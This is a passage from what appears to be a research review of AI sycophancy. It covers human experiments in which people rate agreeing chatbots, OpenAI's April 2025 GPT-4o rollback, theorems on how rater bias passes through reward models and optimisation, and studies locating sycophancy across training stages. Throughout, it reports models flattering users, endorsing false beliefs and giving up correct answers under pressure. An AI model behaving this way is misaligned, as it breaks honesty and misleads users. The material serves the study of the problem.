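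This is consistent with a small bias in the labels, but the study measured how sycophantic the models were and did not test the labels themselves. Any bias in the labels also may not come from people, because developers of open models often use AI judges to create preference data, as the developers of Tülu 3, one of the three models, did.

### The missing record of raters' beliefs

None of these data sets records what the rater believed about the claim. Researchers have to infer it from the prompt, which is reasonable when the rater wrote the prompt and meant it. The inference fails when the rater wrote as an invented user, changed their mind while reading the answers, or was given a prompt someone else wrote.

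It also fails when the prompt expresses no view, as when someone who believes the ten-percent claim asks how much of the brain people use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only examples where the user made a claim, so their study would probably miss any self-agreement in such cases. In the regression, GPT-4 could detect only beliefs that the conversation stated or implied.

Even when the prompt expresses the rater's view, the label doesn't record why the rater chose a response, so a sincere mistake and a wish to have that view supported produce the same label.

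A direct test would ask raters how likely they think a claim is to be true, preferably some time before they see the answers, so that the question does not influence their choice. Raters who believe the claim and raters who don't would then judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. If 55 percent of believers and 45 percent of non-believers chose the false answer, a study would need about 390 independent judgements from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's data contains far more comparisons than that.

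Such a study would still have to account for other differences between the groups, since people who believe a misconception may also know less about the subject and be easier to persuade. Koehler avoided this problem by giving people beliefs about fictitious issues, and a study of AI answers could do the same. Stray and colleagues showed that recording beliefs is practical by collecting the political positions of more than 7,000 people before asking them to rate AI answers. But their participants rated single answers on questions of value, so the data cannot show how a mistaken factual belief changes a choice between two answers.

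## How people rate AI systems that agree with them

Experiments can provide some of the information missing from recorded preference labels. Researchers can ask participants for their views, or let them describe their own situation, then control whether the AI agrees with them and have them rate it. Participants are normally both user and rater, as in author-coupled labelling, so these experiments cannot separate self-agreement from user-agreement. Most of these experiments are about personal conflicts or politics, where the correct answer is harder to identify than for the ten-percent claim.

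### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. They read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum users. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The second (801 people) varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the reply, though an AI had written all of them.

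In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other did not endorse them. The table shows how much higher participants rated the endorsing version on seven-point scales, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
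|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The quality rating is the measure closest to a preference label. Performance trust is belief in the adviser's capability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity. The likelihood of returning is the participant's prediction of their own behaviour, which can depend on how pleasant the exchange was. In the second experiment, believing that a human had written the reply raised the quality rating by 0.64 points, and approval raised it by more.

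Performance trust is the measure closest to an accuracy criterion, because it concerns competence rather than liking. Approval raised performance trust about three-quarters as much as it raised quality ratings in the first two experiments, and almost as much in the third. Asking about competence therefore removed little of the effect. But participants judged the adviser in general, not the correctness of particular statements.

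These differences measure more than agreement bias. A reply can approve of someone's behaviour without sharing their belief. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them, which is flattering but contradicts what the user said. The two versions also differed in substance, since the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

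In the live chats, some of the AI's approval may have been deserved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint of the same title that they asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly so that participants' opinions could change. After talking to the approving version, people rated themselves about one point further "in the right" than people who had talked to the other version. So by the time they rated the AI, it had partly shaped the view it agreed with.

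The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from people rewarding approval, punishing disapproval, or both.

### Comparisons with a neutral AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral AI. They ran GPT-4o without any instruction to take a side, then used a second model call to remove any remaining validating language. In one of their five studies, 391 people described a personal situation, discussed it with either the agreeing AI or the neutral one, and rated the support they received.

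The agreeing AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support, 0.73 higher for esteem (validation and recognition of the person's strengths), and 0.39 higher for giving certainty about what to do next. The difference for informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) was only 0.07 and not statistically significant, which counts against a strong halo effect.

The result was less reassuring when the same team asked a more general question. In a three-week study, people discussed unwise things they were considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Those who used the agreeing AI found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one. The scientists in Koehler's study had also shown more bias in general judgements than in specific ones. Some people in the three-week study may also have counted emotional support as help, an ambiguity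 that Ghafouri and colleagues noted in preference labels.

Another of the studies resembled preference labelling more closely. Each of 500 people had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The agreeing AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. The test statistic Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that about 25 and 20 percent chose the other two.

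If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, the agreeing AI would win about 69 to 73 percent of direct comparisons with either rival. In untied pairs from Anthropic and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won only 59 percent of the time, based on Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures. The three systems differed by design in how they treated the user's views, whereas two ordinary answers may differ only slightly in agreement and much more in other ways.

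People who picked the agreeing AI were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best. They were also more likely than people who picked the challenging AI to say that their choice was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked these people only about advice might have found a smaller preference for agreement. But the reasons people give for a choice are not always why they made it.

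Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a similar contrast in an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart (*Computers in Human Behavior*, October 2026). They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

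The first set of ratings measures enjoyment, and the second is also self-reported, so how much people felt they learned may not match how much they did learn. The length and depth of their replies are better evidence of engagement, although people may write more to defend themselves when a chatbot objects to their views. Still, the same conversations would produce opposite labels depending on whether a developer asked people which chatbot they liked or which had taught them more.

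The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. If that is typical, then in many pairs of ordinary answers, neither answer will really challenge the rater's views.

### When agreement looks unbiased

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about self-agreement, because the researchers asked participants for their political attitudes before the conversation. The study's three experiments had 3,285 participants in total, and Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

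In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the participant's views and another to question them and open the participant to other perspectives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

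Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. An outside observer might well have called both kinds biased, since one always supported the participant's position and the other always questioned it.

Differences in argument quality do not easily explain this result. A supporter of gun control hears the case for it from an agreeing chatbot, while an opponent hears much the same case from a disagreeing one. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced, so both kinds of chatbot should have made similar arguments overall. The comparison therefore comes close to holding the answers fixed and varying the participants' beliefs. It is imperfect because only the agreeing chatbots praised or validated participants. A chatbot that objects to everything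 may also seem to have an agenda, although one that endorses everything should raise the same suspicion.

Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the supposed author of the advice, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective, making them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

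Any accuracy criterion has a problem when raters mistake agreement for neutrality. Asking for accuracy works best when raters can tell that an answer is pleasant but slanted, because they can then enjoy it and still mark it down. Raters who think the answer is neutral see no slant to correct. Warning them about biased answers might make them even more suspicious of the answer that disagrees with them. For example, a rater who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains could read the true answer as one-sided debunking and the false one as a plain statement of fact.

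However, a person who thinks a chatbot selects its facts unfairly could still accept each of them. Some people also don't see disagreement as bias. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study, people who picked the challenging AI were more likely than those who picked the agreeing one to say that it gave the most objective advice. People who choose a challenging AI may be unusual. They had also tried all three systems, which may have made it easier to notice that one of them agreed with everything. Preference labels also come from comparisons, so raters may be less likely to mistake agreement for objectivity when labelling than when rating one chatbot alone.

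### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot normally tells people that their view is reasonable and also supplies facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment by having some agreeing and disagreeing chatbots present facts and others present none.

Validation increased people's enjoyment, but the change in their attitudes came from one-sided facts. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that agreeing chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones, but only when the chatbots gave facts. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, also found a strong effect of one-sided information, along with a smaller effect of a sycophantic tone.

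This division suggests that a better question could remove the part of the preference that comes from validation, since a separate scale might keep credit for validation out of the accuracy rating. Selective facts are harder to correct for because they change what the rater thinks is true. A rater who honestly checks every sentence may find no errors in an answer that lists three real findings in favour of the rater's view and leaves out the stronger findings against it.

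The changes were small. According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot in the gun control experiment made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. One short conversation is unlikely to firmly convince a doubtful rater. But labelling projects often employ the same people for months. Reading many agreeing answers might make a rater more certain, so that they need stronger evidence to choose an answer that corrects them, but none of these experiments tested this.

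The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, but Hall and Hart's default chatbot resembled their validating one. The experiments covered different topics and measured different outcomes, and a model may well be more cautious about gun control than about a user's love life.

### Agreement from a flattering system

People do not always reward agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then adapted to that opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one paid compliments and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

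Participants then said whether the system had seemed artificial, insincere or only trying to please. The researchers reverse-scored these answers to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Tone | System that adapted to the participant's view | System that kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the system seem less authentic when it came with compliments and more authentic when it didn't. One man who talked to the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because "I was making good points", not because of its programming. Among those who got both compliments and agreement, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared the system to a yes-man.

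Sun and Wang conclude that agreement from a complimentary system lowers trust, but their evidence is indirect. They estimate how agreement affects authenticity and how authenticity affects trust. Through authenticity, the effect of agreement on cognitive trust, which covers reliability and expertise, was about 0.16 points lower when the system was complimentary. Agreement also made people less irritated and less critical, which raised cognitive trust by about 0.25 points on average across both tones. Compliments therefore seem to have reduced the benefit of agreement, but may not have made agreement harmful overall.

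People reported less irritation and criticism when the system agreed with them than when it gave both sides. The questions about criticism included whether they had found themselves looking for flaws in how the system presented information. The result fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people search for faults mainly in arguments they dislike, though the score combined the question about flaws with others about anger.

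Participants barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary systems 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81, so the result needs repeating with a clearer contrast. Cheng and colleagues found some support for it in their first experiment, where the increase in moral trust from approval was 0.57 points smaller when the reply was warm and human-like. Tone did not significantly change the effect of approval on quality, performance trust or willingness to return.

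If the pattern is real, raters may notice obvious flattery but miss subtle agreement. Training on their labels could then reduce a model's flattery without making it more likely to correct people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it was too agreeable. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

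OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

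Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users.

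The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they were a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. If users favor agreement, the same bias would raise both the model's reward in training and its scores in the tests.

OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

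OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. More control might not help with agreement bias, since most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the agreeing AI when they had the option.

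The second account focused on how OpenAI approves releases. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and let some users try new models earlier. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes give trained testers more power to overrule ordinary users' ratings, but they don't change what a thumbs-up means.

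The case shows that a developer can release a model with good user ratings and withdraw it days later for being too agreeable. It is much weaker evidence about how users rate agreement with their own views. OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that it "likely" amplified the change, but neither account reports comparing the full update with the same update without the thumbs signal. Memory, fresher data or the way the changes combined could have contributed as much.

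A thumbs-up, like a preference label, doesn't record what the user believed or why they clicked. Much of the behaviour OpenAI describes involved emotions and decisions rather than facts, so users often had no belief for the answer to match. Nobody had asked these users to judge accuracy, so the episode cannot show whether asking would have changed their ratings.

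## How the bias passes into the reward model and the trained model

OpenAI thought users' ratings had probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but it did not show how. Fitting the reward model could weaken or strengthen a bias in the labels, and so could the optimisation that follows. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when the bias survives both steps. They consider prompts that convey a false view, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the view and those that correct it.

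### From mixed pairs to a reward gap

The reward gap on a prompt is the average reward of the endorsing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. Both averages weight each answer by how often the starting model, the language model before this stage of training, would write it. A positive gap means the reward favours endorsement. Labels create a gap only through mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind, because comparing two endorsing answers does not show whether raters prefer endorsement to correction.

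To predict the gap from raters' choices, Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic. For each mixed pair, let *P* be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer. The statistic is the average log-odds of that choice over all the mixed pairs for a prompt:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The log-odds are 0 when raters split evenly, about 0.41 when 60 percent prefer the endorsing answer, and about 2.94 when 95 percent do. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. A reward model that reproduces the raters' choices exactly must therefore have a reward gap equal to *B*.

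This result, Theorem 4 in the paper, assumes that the developer has enough labels to know every *P* exactly and that the reward model can give any answer any reward. It also assumes raters' choices follow the formula the developer fits, which they may not. Under Bradley–Terry, if 73 percent of raters prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, then 88 percent must prefer A to C. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which raters' preferences break this kind of rule. In this example, the bias statistic is 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07, so they slightly favour correction.

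Theorem 5 limits how much a poor fit can matter. Suppose that the true and fitted preference rates on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and that they differ by ε on average. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \geq B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If *B* is 0.41 and all the rates lie between 10 and 90 percent, the gap must be positive as long as the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. If the rates all lie between 30 and 70 percent, the average error can be as high as 8.5 points and the gap must still be positive.

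The statistic includes endorsing choices made for any reason, so an accuracy criterion can reduce it without correcting anyone's beliefs. Suppose half the raters believe the ten-percent claim and choose the endorsing answer 90 percent of the time, while the others choose it 30 percent of the time out of kindness to the user. The endorsing answer then gets 60 percent of all choices. If asking for accuracy cut the second group's rate to 10 percent and had no effect on the believers, the total would fall to 50 percent and the two answers would earn equal reward. But if 60 percent of the raters were believers, the same instruction would leave the total at 58 percent, and the false answer would still earn the higher reward.

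### From a reward gap to more endorsement

In the last step of RLHF, the developer looks for a language model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the starting model. The optimisation strength, β, sets how much the rewards matter compared with staying close. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

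$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Let *A* be 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Theorem 1 gives the resulting change in the rate of endorsement, with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers:

$$\text{change in endorsement} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

Optimisation increases endorsement exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that endorsing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. The theorem holds at any optimisation strength, but it assumes that training finds the best solution separately for each prompt. Real training only approximates that solution, and because all prompts share one set of parameters, changing the model's behaviour on one prompt can affect its behaviour on others.

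If the starting model endorses the false view with probability *p*, then at low strengths that probability changes by approximately β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the reward gap, so the direction of the change depends only on the sign of the gap. Theorem 2 extends this to a set of prompts. If the covariance between endorsement and reward is positive on average across the prompts, endorsement rises at every strength up to some limit, which the theorem does not specify.

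Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer the endorsing answer in every mixed pair. The reward model then gives all endorsing answers the same reward, which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the reward shared by all correcting answers. Optimisation at strength β multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power of β. If the starting model endorses the claim 30 percent of the time, its odds are 3 to 7. At strength 1 they become 4.5 to 7, or 39 percent, and at strength 5 about 22.8 to 7, or 76 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other groups of raters.

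| Raters who prefer the endorsing answer | Endorsement before training | At strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 58% | 30% | 37% | 45% | 68% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 49% | 76% |

The 58 and 50 percent rows match Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for how often raters preferred the answer that agreed inappropriately in Anthropic's data and Community Alignment. A preference that looks small in the labels can therefore have a large effect after strong optimisation. But these figures are averages over very different pairs, and the optimisation strengths have no natural unit, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The table therefore cannot show how far a particular product has moved.

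The effect also depends on the starting rate. Shapira and colleagues point out that it almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the truth regardless of what the user believes. In the 60-percent example, a model that endorses the claim 1 percent of the time would reach only about 7 percent at strength 5, though that is still a sevenfold increase. If the model never endorsed the claim to begin with, the rate would stay at zero.

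### When a majority for endorsement is not enough

The reward gap can be negative even when raters prefer the endorsing answer in most comparisons. Suppose the starting model writes ten different endorsing answers equally often, and raters compare each one with the same correcting answer. For nine of them, 55 percent of raters prefer the endorsing answer. The tenth insults the user, and 95 percent prefer the correction. The log-odds of preferring the endorsing answer are about 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth. The average is about −0.11, so the endorsing answers have a lower average reward than the correction.

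The raters' choices in this example split evenly overall, since the lopsided vote on the tenth pair cancels out the narrow majorities on the others. But even a clear majority of choices for endorsement does not guarantee a positive average log-odds. If the endorsing answer won 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and lost 99 percent of the time in the tenth, raters would choose endorsement 54 percent of the time, and the average log-odds would still be about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

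A negative gap predicts what happens only under weak optimisation, so endorsement can still rise when optimisation is stronger. In the first example, endorsement starts at 30 percent, falls very slightly at strengths below about a third, and rises at higher strengths, reaching 32 percent at strength 1 and 51 percent at strength 5. It rises because training soon makes the insulting answer very rare, and the nine endorsing answers that remain all have higher rewards than the correction.

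The opposite can happen when a few corrections are excellent. Suppose every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. Endorsing answers average 0.5 more reward than corrections, but at strength 1 endorsement falls from 30 percent to about 7 percent, because the model now usually writes the excellent correction. This works only if the starting model sometimes writes such a correction and raters recognise its quality, which they may not do if they firmly believe the ten-percent claim.

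### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without further training. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates has a similar effect to increasing the optimisation strength. Theorem 3 gives the change in endorsement:

$$\text{change in endorsement} = N \times \text{Cov}(A,\, U^{N-1})$$

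Here *U* is an answer's reward percentile as a fraction, meaning the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. The formula holds if the model draws each candidate independently and no candidates tie for first place. An answer at the 90th percentile has a 73 percent chance of outscoring three random others, and one at the median has a 12.5 percent chance. Endorsement therefore rises if endorsing answers are common enough among the highest-scoring answers, regardless of average reward.

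Because only the order of the rewards matters, a narrow majority can have a large effect. In the example where 60 percent of raters prefer endorsement, every endorsing answer outscores every correction, so the system returns a correction only if all N candidates are corrections. If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of endorsing, the chance that the returned answer endorses is 51 percent with two candidates, 76 percent with four and 94 percent with eight. These figures would be the same if only 51 percent of raters had preferred endorsement. In practice, rewards vary among endorsing answers and among corrections, so the two ranges overlap and the effect is usually smaller.

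The average reward gap can be misleading, as the example with the insulting answer shows. The average gap in that example is negative, but 27 percent of the starting model's answers endorse the claim without insulting the user, and all of these score higher than the correction. If the system chose the highest-scoring of four candidates, it would endorse the claim about 72 percent of the time.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

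Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive gaps are, using factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat. In others the user challenges the model's earlier answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

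All three reward models favoured correcting the user's mistake on most prompts. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, they gave a higher reward for repeating the mistake, which would encourage the model to repeat it. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer, and the rates were similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts into those with positive gaps and those with negative gaps, had a different language model answer them freely, and applied best-of-N selection. As N increased, endorsement rose on the prompts with positive gaps and fell on those with negative gaps. The gap measured on scripted answers therefore predicted whether selection would raise or lower endorsement in another model's answers. A version of that second model with further reinforcement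 learning also endorsed users' mistakes more often across all the prompts, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from other features of the training.

Some of the measured gaps may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a real misconception; in one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

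The experiment also measured only rewards. It did not measure the mixed-pair bias in the labels used to train the reward model, so the claim that biased raters caused the gaps depends on the theorems.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them newer, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To rule out errors from lack of knowledge, they kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

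| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would always favour the user's answer when it was right and never when it was wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always favoured right answers from the user, but it also favoured wrong ones more than half the time. DeBERTa, an older model, favoured the user's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. It sometimes rejected a correct answer even when the user had suggested it, so part of its failure is instability rather than agreement.

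The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their rates of wrong agreement range from 24 to 43 percent. Differences in rater bias can't easily explain this range. A reward model starts with the tendencies of the language model it is built from, and a small one may learn to reward agreement with the user more easily than it learns which answers are true.

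Reward models can also penalise a correction for sounding uncertain. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty to the correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A correction that admits doubt could therefore score lower than a confident endorsement even if the reward model had no preference for agreement.

### The Claude 2 preference model

An earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the quality of the correction. They tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which they call a preference model. Its training data combined human judgements of helpfulness, including the data set they had analysed for sycophancy, with AI judgements of harmlessness. They tested it on their 266 misconceptions, using the same persuasive agreeing answers that the crowdworkers had seen.

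The preference model scored the agreeing answer above an unexplained correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. The agreeing answers were also more detailed, and the researchers had selected them for persuasiveness, so the 95 percent figure does not isolate a preference for agreement. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer and suggests that the reward became unreliable where the truth was hardest to recognise.

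The researchers also tested whether prompting the preference model for truthfulness would help. They began each conversation it scored with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection then consistently produced less sycophantic answers. The added exchange evidently helped the preference model make better use of what it had learned about truth, much as an accuracy criterion might help a rater who knows the facts.

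Adding a request for truthfulness did not make the preference model fully reliable. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and best-of-N selection picked one. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary Claude 2 preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. An ideal selector that always favoured truthful answers would have picked one about 25 percent of the time, because some sets of candidates contained no truthful answer. Averaged over all the misconceptions, the request for truthfulness closed only a small part of the gap between the ordinary preference model and the ideal selector.

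Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy in more ordinary tasks. The researchers measured whether an assistant praised an argument more when the user liked it, changed its answer to match the user's guess, or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection from up to 32 candidates made the assistant less likely to change its answer or repeat the mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased praise and repeated mistakes increased.

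Shapira and colleagues' theorems allow for such differences, because endorsement can correlate with reward in one kind of task and not in another. The theorems do not fully explain why the repeated mistakes fell under best-of-N selection and rose during reinforcement learning with the same preference model. The two tests started from different models, and reinforcement learning also used many other prompts. If agreement earned higher rewards on those prompts, training on them could have made the model agree more on the poetry prompts too.

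Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training probably contributed too. They add that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Shapira and colleagues' theorems describe changes from a starting model, so they do not explain how that model came to endorse false views. Before preference training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and usually to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Yang and colleagues found that three small open models were mostly as sycophantic before preference training as after it. They also examined the data used at each stage.

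Researchers identified a pattern of activity inside each of three models that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. For all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the pattern more strongly on average than the rejected ones, so the labels did favour agreement to some extent. But the fine-tuning data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data, and for each model the four data sets that activated the pattern most strongly were all fine-tuning sets. These measurements are only suggestive, because an example can activate the pattern without causing the behaviour.

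These results do not rule out an indirect effect of human raters, because more capable models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not detect sycophancy passed on this way. They also found that in OLMo 3, one of the three models, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training and by another 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

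Studies disagree about where sycophancy begins partly because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the prompt included a claim about the answer, and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered. Every pretrained model they tested already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong.

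The tendency to give way to an objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, though this could be measured in only three of them. The released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. Preference training reduced this tendency in one model family, Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 the tendency increased at every stage after pretraining.

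Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can be misleading. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its original answer's lead. If the correct answer leads by 1 unit of log-odds and a wrong suggestion shifts the model by 2, the model changes its answer. If further training raises the lead to 6 and the shift to 3, the model keeps the correct answer, even though the user's claim affects it more than before. In the models they tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. A low rate of sycophantic answers may therefore reflect a larger lead rather than a weaker response to what users say.

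Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 stages of training. They gave each model a short moral scenario and a verdict presented as its own, then had a user disagree. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they found that most models already gave in to the user before post-training, the stages after pretraining. The test used moral questions and verdicts the models had not chosen, which may explain part of the difference. The extra tendency to change a verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion typically shifted by about 11 percentage points between the pretrained and released versions, rising in some models and falling in others.

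Post-training had a much clearer effect on which questions a model gave in to pressure on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for Tülu 3 8B from the behavior of related models, after accounting for how Tülu 3 8B behaved without pressure. Using the version from its own preference-training stage removed 85 percent of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model developed from the same pretrained model removed only 19 percent. Reward gaps could produce this pattern, since training would increase endorsement on prompts with a positive gap and reduce it on the others, leaving the average almost unchanged. Huang and Cai did not measure rewards, so this explanation is untested.

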